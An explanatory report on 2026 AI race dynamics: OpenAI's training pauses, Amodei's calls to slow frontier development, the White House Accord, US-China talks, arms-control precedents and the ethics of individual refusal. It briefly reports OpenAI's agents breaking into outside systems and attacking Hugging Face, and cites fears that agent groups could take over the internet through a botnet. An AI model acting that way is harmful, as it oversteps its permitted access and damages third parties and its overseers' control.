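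In Gan's race model, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5, which gives a rough idea of how much a short delay might matter. The two pauses lasted about 20 days in total, counting the second from its announcement. If one of three evenly matched labs fell 20 days behind, its chance of winning would drop from 33% to 32%. OpenAI's real delay was probably longer, because its largest planned run was on hold and much of its research had to move to more secure systems. A six-month delay would lower the chance to about 24%.

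Under Gan's assumptions, a company can pause for a few weeks without giving up the race. Executives who argue that no company can slow down alone have a stronger case if they mean a pause of a year or more.

### Rivals, cost or a mistake about the danger

OpenAI's rivals were about as close in August 2026 as they had been in June, but the company sharply increased its safety effort because a real attack by its own agents had given it new evidence about its models. In the laboratory, by contrast, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no measurable difference to how people behaved.

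The company's account of its earlier monitoring suggests that it also misjudged the risk. Before July, it concentrated on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and left some other work with tools unmonitored. Cost may have influenced that decision, since monitoring uses so much computing power. A developer with no rivals would also have wanted to save that money, but it wouldn't have had to worry that spending it would mean falling behind. Competition adds to the pressure of cost, so outsiders can't easily separate the two.

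OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause, which the race models allow for. An agent that breaks into other companies' computers exposes OpenAI to lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, and the same abilities could threaten its own systems. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence of what a company would do about a danger that fell mainly on outsiders and that nobody else had noticed. The September pause is somewhat better evidence of this than the August one, because the incident that led to it was less serious.

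The clearest sign that competition affects safety is in the rules companies write for themselves. OpenAI's clause explicitly allows it to lower safeguards in response to a rival's conduct, though this doesn't show that it has done so. The shortened reviews may be real cuts, but it is less certain that competition caused them, and OpenAI's decision about persuasion seems to reflect its view of the risk rather than competition. On this evidence, competition explains some of the pressure on safety, but nobody has measured how much.

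OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concluded from the events of that summer that no lab should keep scaling up its models at maximum speed. He argued this in an essay described in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

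## Can rivals agree to slow down together?

In September 2026, leaders at OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a call from Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development within nine hours of his making it. By early December, the companies still had no shared limit on the pace of development, and the US and Chinese governments had agreed on little beyond general principles and a channel for talks. The claim that developers can't change the outcome even by acting together therefore looks weaker than it did in the spring, but nobody has disproved it. Earlier treaties on other dangerous technologies help show what a joint slowdown would need.

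### Nine hours in September

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, echoed the warning. According to Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, people paid attention this time because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer and Anthropic had just reported that people were trying to use its models for research that could help them build biological weapons.

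In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. But by 2026 he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

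The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from governments because some forms of coordination may be illegal.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. That step would let outside evaluators check whether a company was keeping a later promise to slow down, though it doesn't slow anything down itself. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

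*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the responses to Dario Amodei's essay. The essay appeared at 10 a.m., and an hour later Musk wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also promised that OpenAI would take in outside evaluators, and said the company didn't have to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before acting on safety.

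Musk's reply was the most surprising. He had signed a 2023 letter asking for a pause but, as Berkowitz notes, had not joined the industry-wide calls for a slowdown that came before Amodei's essay. In June, Giansiracusa had given a slowdown no chance and said Musk alone would prevent it. One company's public move had helped change what its rivals were willing to say, and thorough fatalists would not expect a single company to have that much influence.

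The essay was only part of the reason for this. More than a thousand employees had signed the July statement, Altman had already spoken of a need to slow down, and members of Congress were demanding action, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. Agreeing with Amodei also didn't commit Musk and Hassabis to any specific action.

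Martin sees a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if people can invent something, somebody eventually will. That belief counts against an indefinite pause but not against slowing down. Martin also thinks the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. A friendly social media post offers very little assurance of that.

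### Who would gain

President Trump resisted the idea, and his administration didn't want to lose the American lead over China. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

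Chinese critics made a similar accusation. In *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, the Beijing analyst Zhang Xiaorong calls the proposal a way for front-runners to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. Liu Dian of Fudan University argues that large companies can absorb the cost of audits and safety tests, while newcomers would struggle. The article also notes that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion by selling shares, and that the company had committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's computing services over ten years. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had made a similar point in June about Anthropic's earlier call for a pause.

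In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the danger worse, and rejects the idea that any AI future is inevitable. But Karpf doesn't want the industry to regulate itself, especially under the guidance of the winning company.

A rule that slows everyone equally helps whoever is ahead, as critics say, but it could still make everyone safer. A leader that expects to keep its position also has less to lose by accepting a limit, so its offer is more believable. Rivals that are behind are harder to persuade. Amodei wants China to accept limits on its pace while the United States keeps denying it advanced chips. Such a deal would offer China some safety but keep it permanently in second place. A Chinese government that worried less than Amodei about losing control of AI would have little reason to accept.

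### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of controls:

- Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
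- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord allows for the measures to become law later, but it creates no legal requirements now. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks treated the work as finished (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

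The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it wouldn't slow the race in his model, because each lab would gain as much as before by speeding up. The audits could still reduce the risk by making labs more careful at a given pace. In practice, an auditor could also cause a delay by finding a fault that the board couldn't ignore. Boards may need auditors' help, since the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

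That same day, OpenAI announced a personal assistant and other products designed to make AI more independent, none of which broke the accord.

### Did anyone slow down?

For more than two months, there was little sign that the September endorsements had changed anyone's pace. Global Times cited a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had not paused or slowed its own work. Global Times also criticised OpenAI for releasing GPT-6 Astra, but that release came before Amodei's essay, so it can't show whether OpenAI meant what it said afterwards. OpenAI's decision to postpone its share sale isn't evidence that the essay worked either, because Altman had announced it in an interview the day before the essay appeared. OpenAI did slow down when it paused training twice, but it did so in response to its own security failures, not as part of a bargain with competitors.

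The clearest change came on November 30, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic was delaying some of its training. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that the company was postponing the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one.

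Falling six weeks behind would only slightly reduce a lab's chance of winning, from 33% to 31% for one of three evenly matched labs, based on Gan's figure for the value of a head start. Investors didn't seem alarmed either. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, whereas AI shares in general had fallen after the September essay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that a company's shares always fall when it slows down.

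Anthropic took these steps alone, so they are better evidence of what one developer can do than of what rivals can do together. They may make an agreement easier to reach by showing that a leading company can accept a limit and stay in business. Amodei wants Congress to go further and pass a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the pace of frontier development generally. Since January he has changed his mind about whether developers can slow down together, but he still considers a complete stop both infeasible and undesirable.

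### Washington and Beijing

In the autumn of 2026, the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, publicly asked for cooperation on AI safety, and the American president held back. Yet people who doubt that a joint slowdown is possible usually cite China as the obstacle.

The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that when Xi visited the White House on September 24, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs. The two did agree to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Amodei welcomed the plan, which included a hotline for reporting incidents. About a week later, Trump again rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

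Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told the other leaders there that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on its risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They still agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its restrictions on selling AI chips to China just before the meeting.

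The most specific result concerned military AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi both wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work. Keeping humans involved in these decisions would also not affect how fast companies train new models.

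Xi's requests weaken the argument that talks are pointless because China would never consider them. They don't prove that China would keep to a limit, since a country that is behind gains when the leader slows down, and asking for cooperation commits it to very little. Nobody has tested whether China would accept inspections in exchange for something it wants, such as chips.

### What an agreement would need

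An agreement to slow down needs a measurable limit. One option is to cap the share of computing power that each lab spends on making its models more capable. The cap would have to be tight. In Gan's scenario, cutting that share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to about 22, because the labs keep adding chips and so reach each stage with more computing power.

Another option is Anthropic's waiting period. Suppose a lab produces a new model every 90 days, each with the help of the one before. A 14-day wait would stretch the cycle to 104 days at most. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would stretch the cycle to between 150 and 180 days. The delay would be shorter if the lab made good use of its older models in the meantime, or if it would have spent those weeks on testing anyway.

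Governments could also cap risk directly. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, on which Gan bases his scenario, outside assessors estimate the danger from each company's models and the government sets a maximum. The project assumes this would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. A cap on risk requires the tests that Anthropic has found hard to interpret. Computing power is easier to measure but only loosely related to danger.

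Each side must then be able to check that the others are keeping to the limit. Evaluators embedded in companies could do this, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Checking is harder between countries, because neither the United States nor China is likely to give the other's inspectors free access to its best laboratories. The two countries could start by monitoring chips and large data centres, which are difficult to conceal. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now, so that they are ready if both countries decide they want a deal.

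Cheating also has to have consequences. In the two-developer table at the beginning, a developer gains 30 points by going fast, so a guaranteed penalty of more than 30 is enough to deter it. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to be more than 60. If they catch a tenth, it has to be more than 300, three times the value of the prize. No court could collect that much from a company, let alone a superpower. Better inspection therefore helps more than harsher punishment. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the only punishment is that the other firm starts racing again, and this works best when the firms can see each other's progress.

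A slowdown also has to account for firms and countries outside the agreement. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If American labs were six months ahead and cut their pace by a quarter while Chinese labs kept theirs, the lead would last two years. If they cut it by half, the lead would last one year. Either way, they would have given up six months of progress by the time China caught up. The lead might last longer than this, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have less to copy if American labs slowed down. Once the lead was gone, the slowdown could continue only if China joined it.

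### A market leader that asked for rules

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of an agreement that later drew in countries that had not signed at first. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that were used in refrigerators and spray cans and that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed it that September. The first version required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998, and later amendments required rich countries to phase them out almost completely by 1996. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

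Members of the Montreal Protocol could not buy CFCs from countries that stayed out, and later could not sell to them either, so staying out meant losing trade. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped pay for their new equipment. China and India joined soon after rich countries agreed to create the fund. Access to advanced chips could similarly encourage countries to join an AI agreement, but only if the United States were willing to offer chips to countries that accepted limits as well as withhold them from those that didn't.

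DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, opposed regulation for years before coming out in favour of international limits in 1986. It feared that Congress would otherwise restrict only American producers, and it was well placed to sell substitutes. The accusations against Anthropic would largely have applied to DuPont too, yet the treaty worked. When a market leader has selfish reasons for wanting a rule, the details are worth checking, but the rule can still be useful.

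Scientists can also measure CFCs in the air, which doesn't require permission to enter a factory. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although production was supposed to have ended. A year later, another team traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again.

### The tests that everyone could detect

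Nuclear rivals have restrained themselves too, though their first attempt failed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The pause lasted almost three years without a treaty. On September 1, 1961, the Soviet Union began a long series of tests that it had prepared in secret, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed testing two weeks later. A voluntary pause among AI companies could end just as abruptly.

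In 1963, the same three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could detect such explosions from a distance, for instance by collecting radioactive dust. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. Small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the Soviet Union would accept only two or three inspections a year, while the Americans wanted at least seven.

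The three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere but continued the arms race with underground tests. France and China refused to sign and tested in the open air, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty therefore reduced radioactive fallout without slowing the competition much. A cap on large training runs might have a similar effect, because labs could put more effort into better algorithms, which need less computing power and are much harder for outsiders to see.

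### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention was more ambitious and much less successful at restraining the Soviet Union, one of its main sponsors. Countries began signing it in 1972, and it came into force in 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but included no inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

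The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its programme to make them. From the early 1970s, an organisation called Biopreparat developed the weapons while posing as a civilian drug and vaccine business. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Other countries learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992.

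The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty. Some people who worked in the Soviet programme later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If so, the two governments could have failed to get a real ban even if both preferred one, because neither could prove its good faith.

Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats and expose companies' secrets. AI developers could raise both objections. A data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one serving customers, just as a laboratory growing anthrax for a weapon looks much like one growing it for a vaccine.

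### Where AI is different

Sceptics think AI is a worse candidate for a treaty than any of these technologies. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the University of Pennsylvania, argues that traditional arms control doesn't suit artificial general intelligence, partly because the same model can serve civilian and military purposes. Nobody lost a profitable product when atmospheric nuclear tests ended, and manufacturers found substitutes for CFCs, but there is no harmless substitute for a more capable AI model. One proposal in the collection is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

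Amodei proposes limiting the speed of AI development while letting companies keep selling their models and governments keep using them. He compares this with Cold War limits on missiles, which reduced the possible destruction but left each side able to deter the other. He thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest agreement to reach with China. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. Of the three, the ban on dangerous uses would do the least to slow the race.

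The gain from cheating may also be far larger in AI. A factory that secretly makes CFC-11 earns some extra money, whereas a lab that secretly speeds up might gain a lead that nobody can close. This could happen quickly. In Gan's scenario, labs at full speed need about 15 months to make the first half of the takeoff period's progress and only 3 months to make the rest. Inspectors who took three months to notice a violation near the end would be too late.

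In the same scenario, those last three months contain three quarters of the total danger. A government that believed this would have a strong reason not to cheat then, even if it was sure of getting away with it. Without that belief, it would see only the benefits of winning. Agreement about the danger could therefore matter as much as inspection. Countries signed the ozone treaty before scientists had confirmed that CFCs were causing the hole over Antarctica, which suggests that such agreement doesn't have to be complete.

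The last difficulty is the lack of time. Favaro and Clark of Anthropic pointed out that countries took decades to build earlier verification systems, while Amodei's worst fears concern the next year. A forum post, *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, predicts hurried decisions rather than careful preparation. In its scenario, a president calls an emergency meeting and works towards a deal with China using whatever verification methods already exist.

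Rivals have agreed to slow down before. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks. Talks on a complete ban had failed for nearly five years. The negotiators could move quickly because they settled for banning only the tests they already knew how to detect. AI negotiators in a similar hurry would have far fewer proven ways to detect violations, unless governments and companies develop them beforehand.

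## If someone else would build it anyway, does one person's refusal matter?

A person who refuses a job at an AI company may leave only a vacancy, which someone else soon fills. Hinton called this kind of reasoning "the normal excuse" for his own part in developing AI. Philosophers have examined the same excuse since at least the 1970s, mostly with examples from weapons research, elections and pollution. Written out as an argument, it has two premises and a conclusion:

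1. The outcome will be the same whether or not I take part.
2. If an act doesn't change an outcome, that outcome can't make the act wrong.
3. So my taking part isn't wrong.

The conclusion holds only if nothing else, such as a broken promise, makes taking part wrong. A willing replacement also doesn't guarantee the same outcome. The replacement might be slower or less careful, in which case advanced AI would still arrive, but later or with a different level of risk.

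### Glover's weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed the argument in a 1975 essay, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, later published in Polish (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. A hired killer or an overseer of a gas chamber could say the same, and few people would accept it as an excuse.

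As a consequentialist, Glover judges acts by their results, so he accepts that an act with no effect on the outcome isn't wrong. But he doubts that the scientist's choice has no effect. If the scientist refuses, he can look for more useful research, whereas the person who would take the job in his place probably doesn't choose work for its value to society. Colleagues who respect him may think less of weapons research if he turns it down on principle. He can also campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite.

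Some of these effects can grow in what Glover calls a spiral. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, so even fewer people buy it. Resignations might spread similarly, though it is hard to tell how much Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic added to the calls for a slowdown in September 2026.

Side effects don't always favour refusing. Glover imagines a scientist with little influence, a large family to support and almost no chance of other work, and concedes that this scientist may do better to take the job.

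Some people would refuse to build it even if someone else would. Glover names their view after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come to rule the world, but not with his help. Glover tests the view with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. If the visitor refuses, he kills no one, but all twenty die. Glover thinks we can admire someone who couldn't bring himself to shoot and still think he made the wrong choice. But the visitor knows that shooting one captive will save the other nineteen, while someone who joins an AI lab to make it safer can only hope that it works.

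### Small is different from none

People sometimes say instead that their part is too small to matter. Glover answers this with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. At first each bandit steals one villager's meal. They return a week later but feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every plate. Each plate holds 100 beans, so the villagers lose their whole lunch again, although none of them would have noticed losing one bean. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, which equals one whole lunch.

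By the same reasoning, a researcher who adds a thousandth of the danger from an AI project can't treat that contribution as zero. But the story doesn't cover replacement. If another bandit were waiting to take the place of anyone who stayed home, the villagers' lunch would be taken either way.

An example in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) shows why it matters whether others would do the same thing anyway. 100 miners are trapped underground, and four people must stand on a platform to raise the lift. Five are available, and one of them could instead save ten other people elsewhere. If all five go to the platform, the fifth saves nobody, because four would have been enough, and the ten other people die. Dividing the 100 lives equally would still credit each of the five with saving 20, which makes joining the others look better than saving ten.

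The argument that someone else would do the work anyway applies to good work as well as harmful work. If an equally good candidate would have taken a safety researcher's job, the researcher can't take credit for all the good done in it. Anyone who uses the argument to excuse the harm in their work must discount the benefits in the same way.

### Two gunmen

Parfit also argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, but if that were a good excuse, neither would have done wrong.

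Two equally able candidates for one AI job are in a similar position, since the post stays empty only if both refuse it. The comparison isn't exact, because both gunmen fire but only one candidate does the job. It would be odd to blame the other candidate for that work.

Parfit later changed his mind. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what a group does together. His example of the gunmen still troubles many people, but someone who agrees with his later view would have to dispute the other premise, that one person's choice changes nothing.

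### Chickens, switches and car trips

An act that probably changes nothing may still have a chance of changing a great deal. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) uses the example of buying a factory-farmed chicken. The chicken is already dead, but buying it could lead the butcher to order more. Suppose the butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever 25 have sold. A shopper who doesn't know how many others will buy has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an extra order. The expected harm, which is the harm multiplied by its probability, is therefore the suffering of one chicken. Kagan assumes that this suffering outweighs the shopper's enjoyment of eating the bird.

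Suppose every tenth departure from an AI lab delays a project by ten months and the others have no effect. A researcher who has no idea how many colleagues will leave has a 1 in 10 chance of causing the delay, so leaving delays the project by one month on average.

Kagan allows an exception for people who know their choice won't change the outcome. If a shopper learns that exactly 66 other chickens will sell that day, buying the 67th won't affect the butcher's order, and the objection to buying it disappears. A junior engineer who knows that a lab has hundreds of equally good applicants is in much the same position.

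In a harder example, 1,000 people each control one switch on a torture machine. Each switch raises the current by too little for the victim to notice, but all of them together cause terrible pain. Kagan argues that this is impossible as described. If asked whether it hurts, the victim would say "no" with every switch off and "yes" with every switch on. At some point the answer must change, so at least one switch makes a difference the victim can feel. Anyone about to flip a switch therefore risks flipping that one.

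Julia Nefsky disagreed in a reply to Kagan. In *The Problem of Collective Impact*, Nefsky (2016) says she thinks some acts have no chance of making a difference, and others have a chance too small to matter in practice. She also thinks an act can help without making a difference. For example, someone who votes for Hillary Clinton in a large election doesn't expect to decide the result, but still sees the vote as progress towards a Clinton win, and Nefsky thinks the voter is right. Being involved isn't enough to help, though, because a contribution can be superfluous.

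In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky argues that judging acts by their expected harm gives the wrong answers even when a single act has a real chance of doing harm. Ms. Lavish drives a large car for fun most Sundays, while Ms. Green hardly drives except for an occasional trip to the woods to hike. If one trip by each produces the same emissions and gives the same pleasure, then judged by expected harm, either both trips are wrong or neither is. Nefsky thinks Ms. Lavish is doing something wrong and Ms. Green isn't, and concludes that people have a duty to hold back often enough over time, though not on every occasion.

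That works better for some decisions in AI than for others. A researcher can turn down some projects and accept others over a career, but someone deciding whether to join a lab faces a single choice, which can't be resolved by refusing often enough.

### A 1 in 1,000 chance of a month's delay

Suppose a senior researcher's departure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of delaying a project by a month. The average delay is about 43 minutes, but there is a 99.9% chance of no delay.

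Even an effect this small should count. Parfit points out that we would expect a nuclear engineer to take seriously a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. If a month's delay would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%, the researcher's departure would lower it by one in a million. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that reduction would save 8,000 lives on average, a large benefit to weigh against a salary.

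It doesn't follow that the researcher should leave. If the delay let a more reckless rival finish first and raised the chance of catastrophe to 10.1%, leaving would cause 8,000 more deaths on average. A tiny chance of affecting a huge outcome makes the decision important, but to know which choice is better, the researcher would need to know whether delaying this particular project makes the world safer. That is much harder to estimate than the chance of causing the delay.

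Delaying one project by a month may also delay the danger by much less than a month. Nefsky describes Mark Budolfson's similar point about driving, that if one person stays at home, other drivers push emissions past the same level almost immediately. If a rival lab would reach the same stage only a week after the project's original date, the world gains a week at most, and the average delay falls from 43 minutes to ten. That time reduces the risk only if people use it to make AI safer.

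The researcher also can't estimate the effect of a mass resignation by multiplying these figures, because a lab may easily replace the first few people who leave but struggle to replace the hundredth.

### How replaceable is one person?

Being replaceable is a matter of degree. Suppose a researcher leaves a lab two years earlier than they otherwise would have. The lab takes three months to fill the post, and the successor works 80% as fast. Over those two years, the successor does what the original researcher would have done in 16.8 months, so the lab loses 30% of the work.

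The loss would be larger for someone with a rare skill and close to zero for someone with many equally able competitors. It could even be negative if the lab hired someone better. Insiders who say that others would do their work just as well sometimes understate skills for which their employers pay them very large salaries.

The effect of refusing also depends on where the replacement comes from. If the replacement comes from a rival AI lab, that lab then has a vacancy, and the industry is one researcher short until somebody joins from outside. If they come from medical research, AI development loses little, but one fewer scientist is working on medicine.

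### A careful person's place

The best argument for staying is that a careful person's job may go to a careless one. Suppose a safety reviewer would stop nine out of ten dangerous releases, while the likely successor would stop only five. If there is a 1% chance that such a release comes up for review, the reviewer's departure raises the chance of a dangerous release going ahead from 0.1% to 0.5%. If one in 1,000 of those releases would cause a catastrophe, leaving raises the risk of catastrophe by four in a million. That is four times as much risk as the senior researcher in the earlier example could remove by leaving. These figures are invented, but they show how staying could easily be the better choice.

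The argument for staying only works if it matters who does the job, so the reviewer can't also claim that it makes no difference.

Whether refusing matters also depends on the job. A careful reviewer with the power to stop a release can do a lot of good, but an engineer who makes training faster may have few chances to use good judgment and may speed up the project more than a less able replacement would. People are also likely to overestimate how much more careful they are than their replacement would be, especially when they want to keep the job.

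Glover also warns that people who take harmful work and do it slowly on purpose may become less honest elsewhere, because deceiving an employer every day is hard to confine to one part of life. A researcher who openly argues for more testing doesn't face that problem, though a respected researcher's involvement may still make the project look safer than it is.

### When everyone gives the same excuse

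When many people each join an AI race because they believe someone else would do the work anyway, together they can provide the staff it needs. Suppose a lab needs 100 researchers and 500 people are qualified and willing. Of these, 420 have serious doubts about the project and 80 have none. Any one of the 420 can truthfully say that the lab would find a replacement. But if all 420 refused, the lab would be 20 people short.

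If only 300 had doubts and all of them refused, the lab could still fill every post from the other 200, though it might have to hire less able people. Karnofsky's view that plenty of others want to win suggests that AI is closer to this case, at least for ordinary roles. For rarer skills, the people with doubts may be a larger share of those who can do the work.

*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) draws a similar distinction. If everyone else is determined to cause a harm whatever one person does, refusing to join them achieves nothing, and the blame lies with the others. The excuse that refusing would achieve nothing is much more troubling when the people who together cause the harm all rely on it. It therefore matters whether an AI researcher's likely replacements don't care about the danger, or have the same doubts and are staying for the same reason.

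Someone in the second group has options besides quitting alone. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argues that even a person who has chosen the best act available to them individually should ask whether a group could do better, and try to persuade the group if there is a chance of success. If a pledge to stop work took effect only once enough people had signed, as in the May 2026 proposal for frontier researchers, the 420 could find each other before any of them gave up a job.

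## What besides competition could make insiders feel powerless?

A researcher who thinks they would be replaced if they quit may be right, but they could come to think so even if their lab had no rivals. Suppose one company had no competitors and employed 5,000 people. Most of them would still have little say over what it built and would still want to keep their salaries, and those who most disliked the work would still be the most likely to leave. Any of these could make the staff seem fatalistic even if every race model were wrong.

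### Waiting for someone else to act

People often feel less obliged to act when others could act instead, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Research on it began after the New York Times reported in 1964 that 38 people had watched a man kill Kitty Genovese without calling the police, as Barleben and O'Mahony recount in *Bystander Effect*. Later research found the story was badly exaggerated, but the experiments it inspired don't depend on its accuracy.

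Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put each student alone in a room to discuss college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One speaker, who had mentioned being prone to seizures, began to choke and beg for help.

| Other people the student thought were listening | Students | Reported it before the fit ended | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
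| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Many of the students who did nothing had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they weren't indifferent. Students who thought others were listening said this hadn't affected what they did, so people may not notice when the presence of colleagues affects them.

But the students didn't think they were powerless, since they only had to open the door and tell someone. So the experiment explains how people can fail to act without being fatalistic. It would tell us about fatalism too only if people who haven't acted later persuade themselves that acting would have been useless. That is plausible, but Darley and Latané didn't test it.

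Later studies support a weaker version of the effect. *The Bystander-Effect* (2011), by Peter Fischer and colleagues, combined experiments on more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others made people less likely to help, though the effect was smaller in dangerous emergencies. For *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Richard Philpot and colleagues watched security camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten, and more often when more people were present.

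These findings are compatible because a group can be likely to produce one helper even if each member is less likely to help. With Darley and Latané's figures, the chance that at least one of five bystanders reports the seizure before it ends is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, almost the same as for a single bystander. A larger group mainly delays help. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone bystanders had reported the seizure, while none of the students in the largest groups had.

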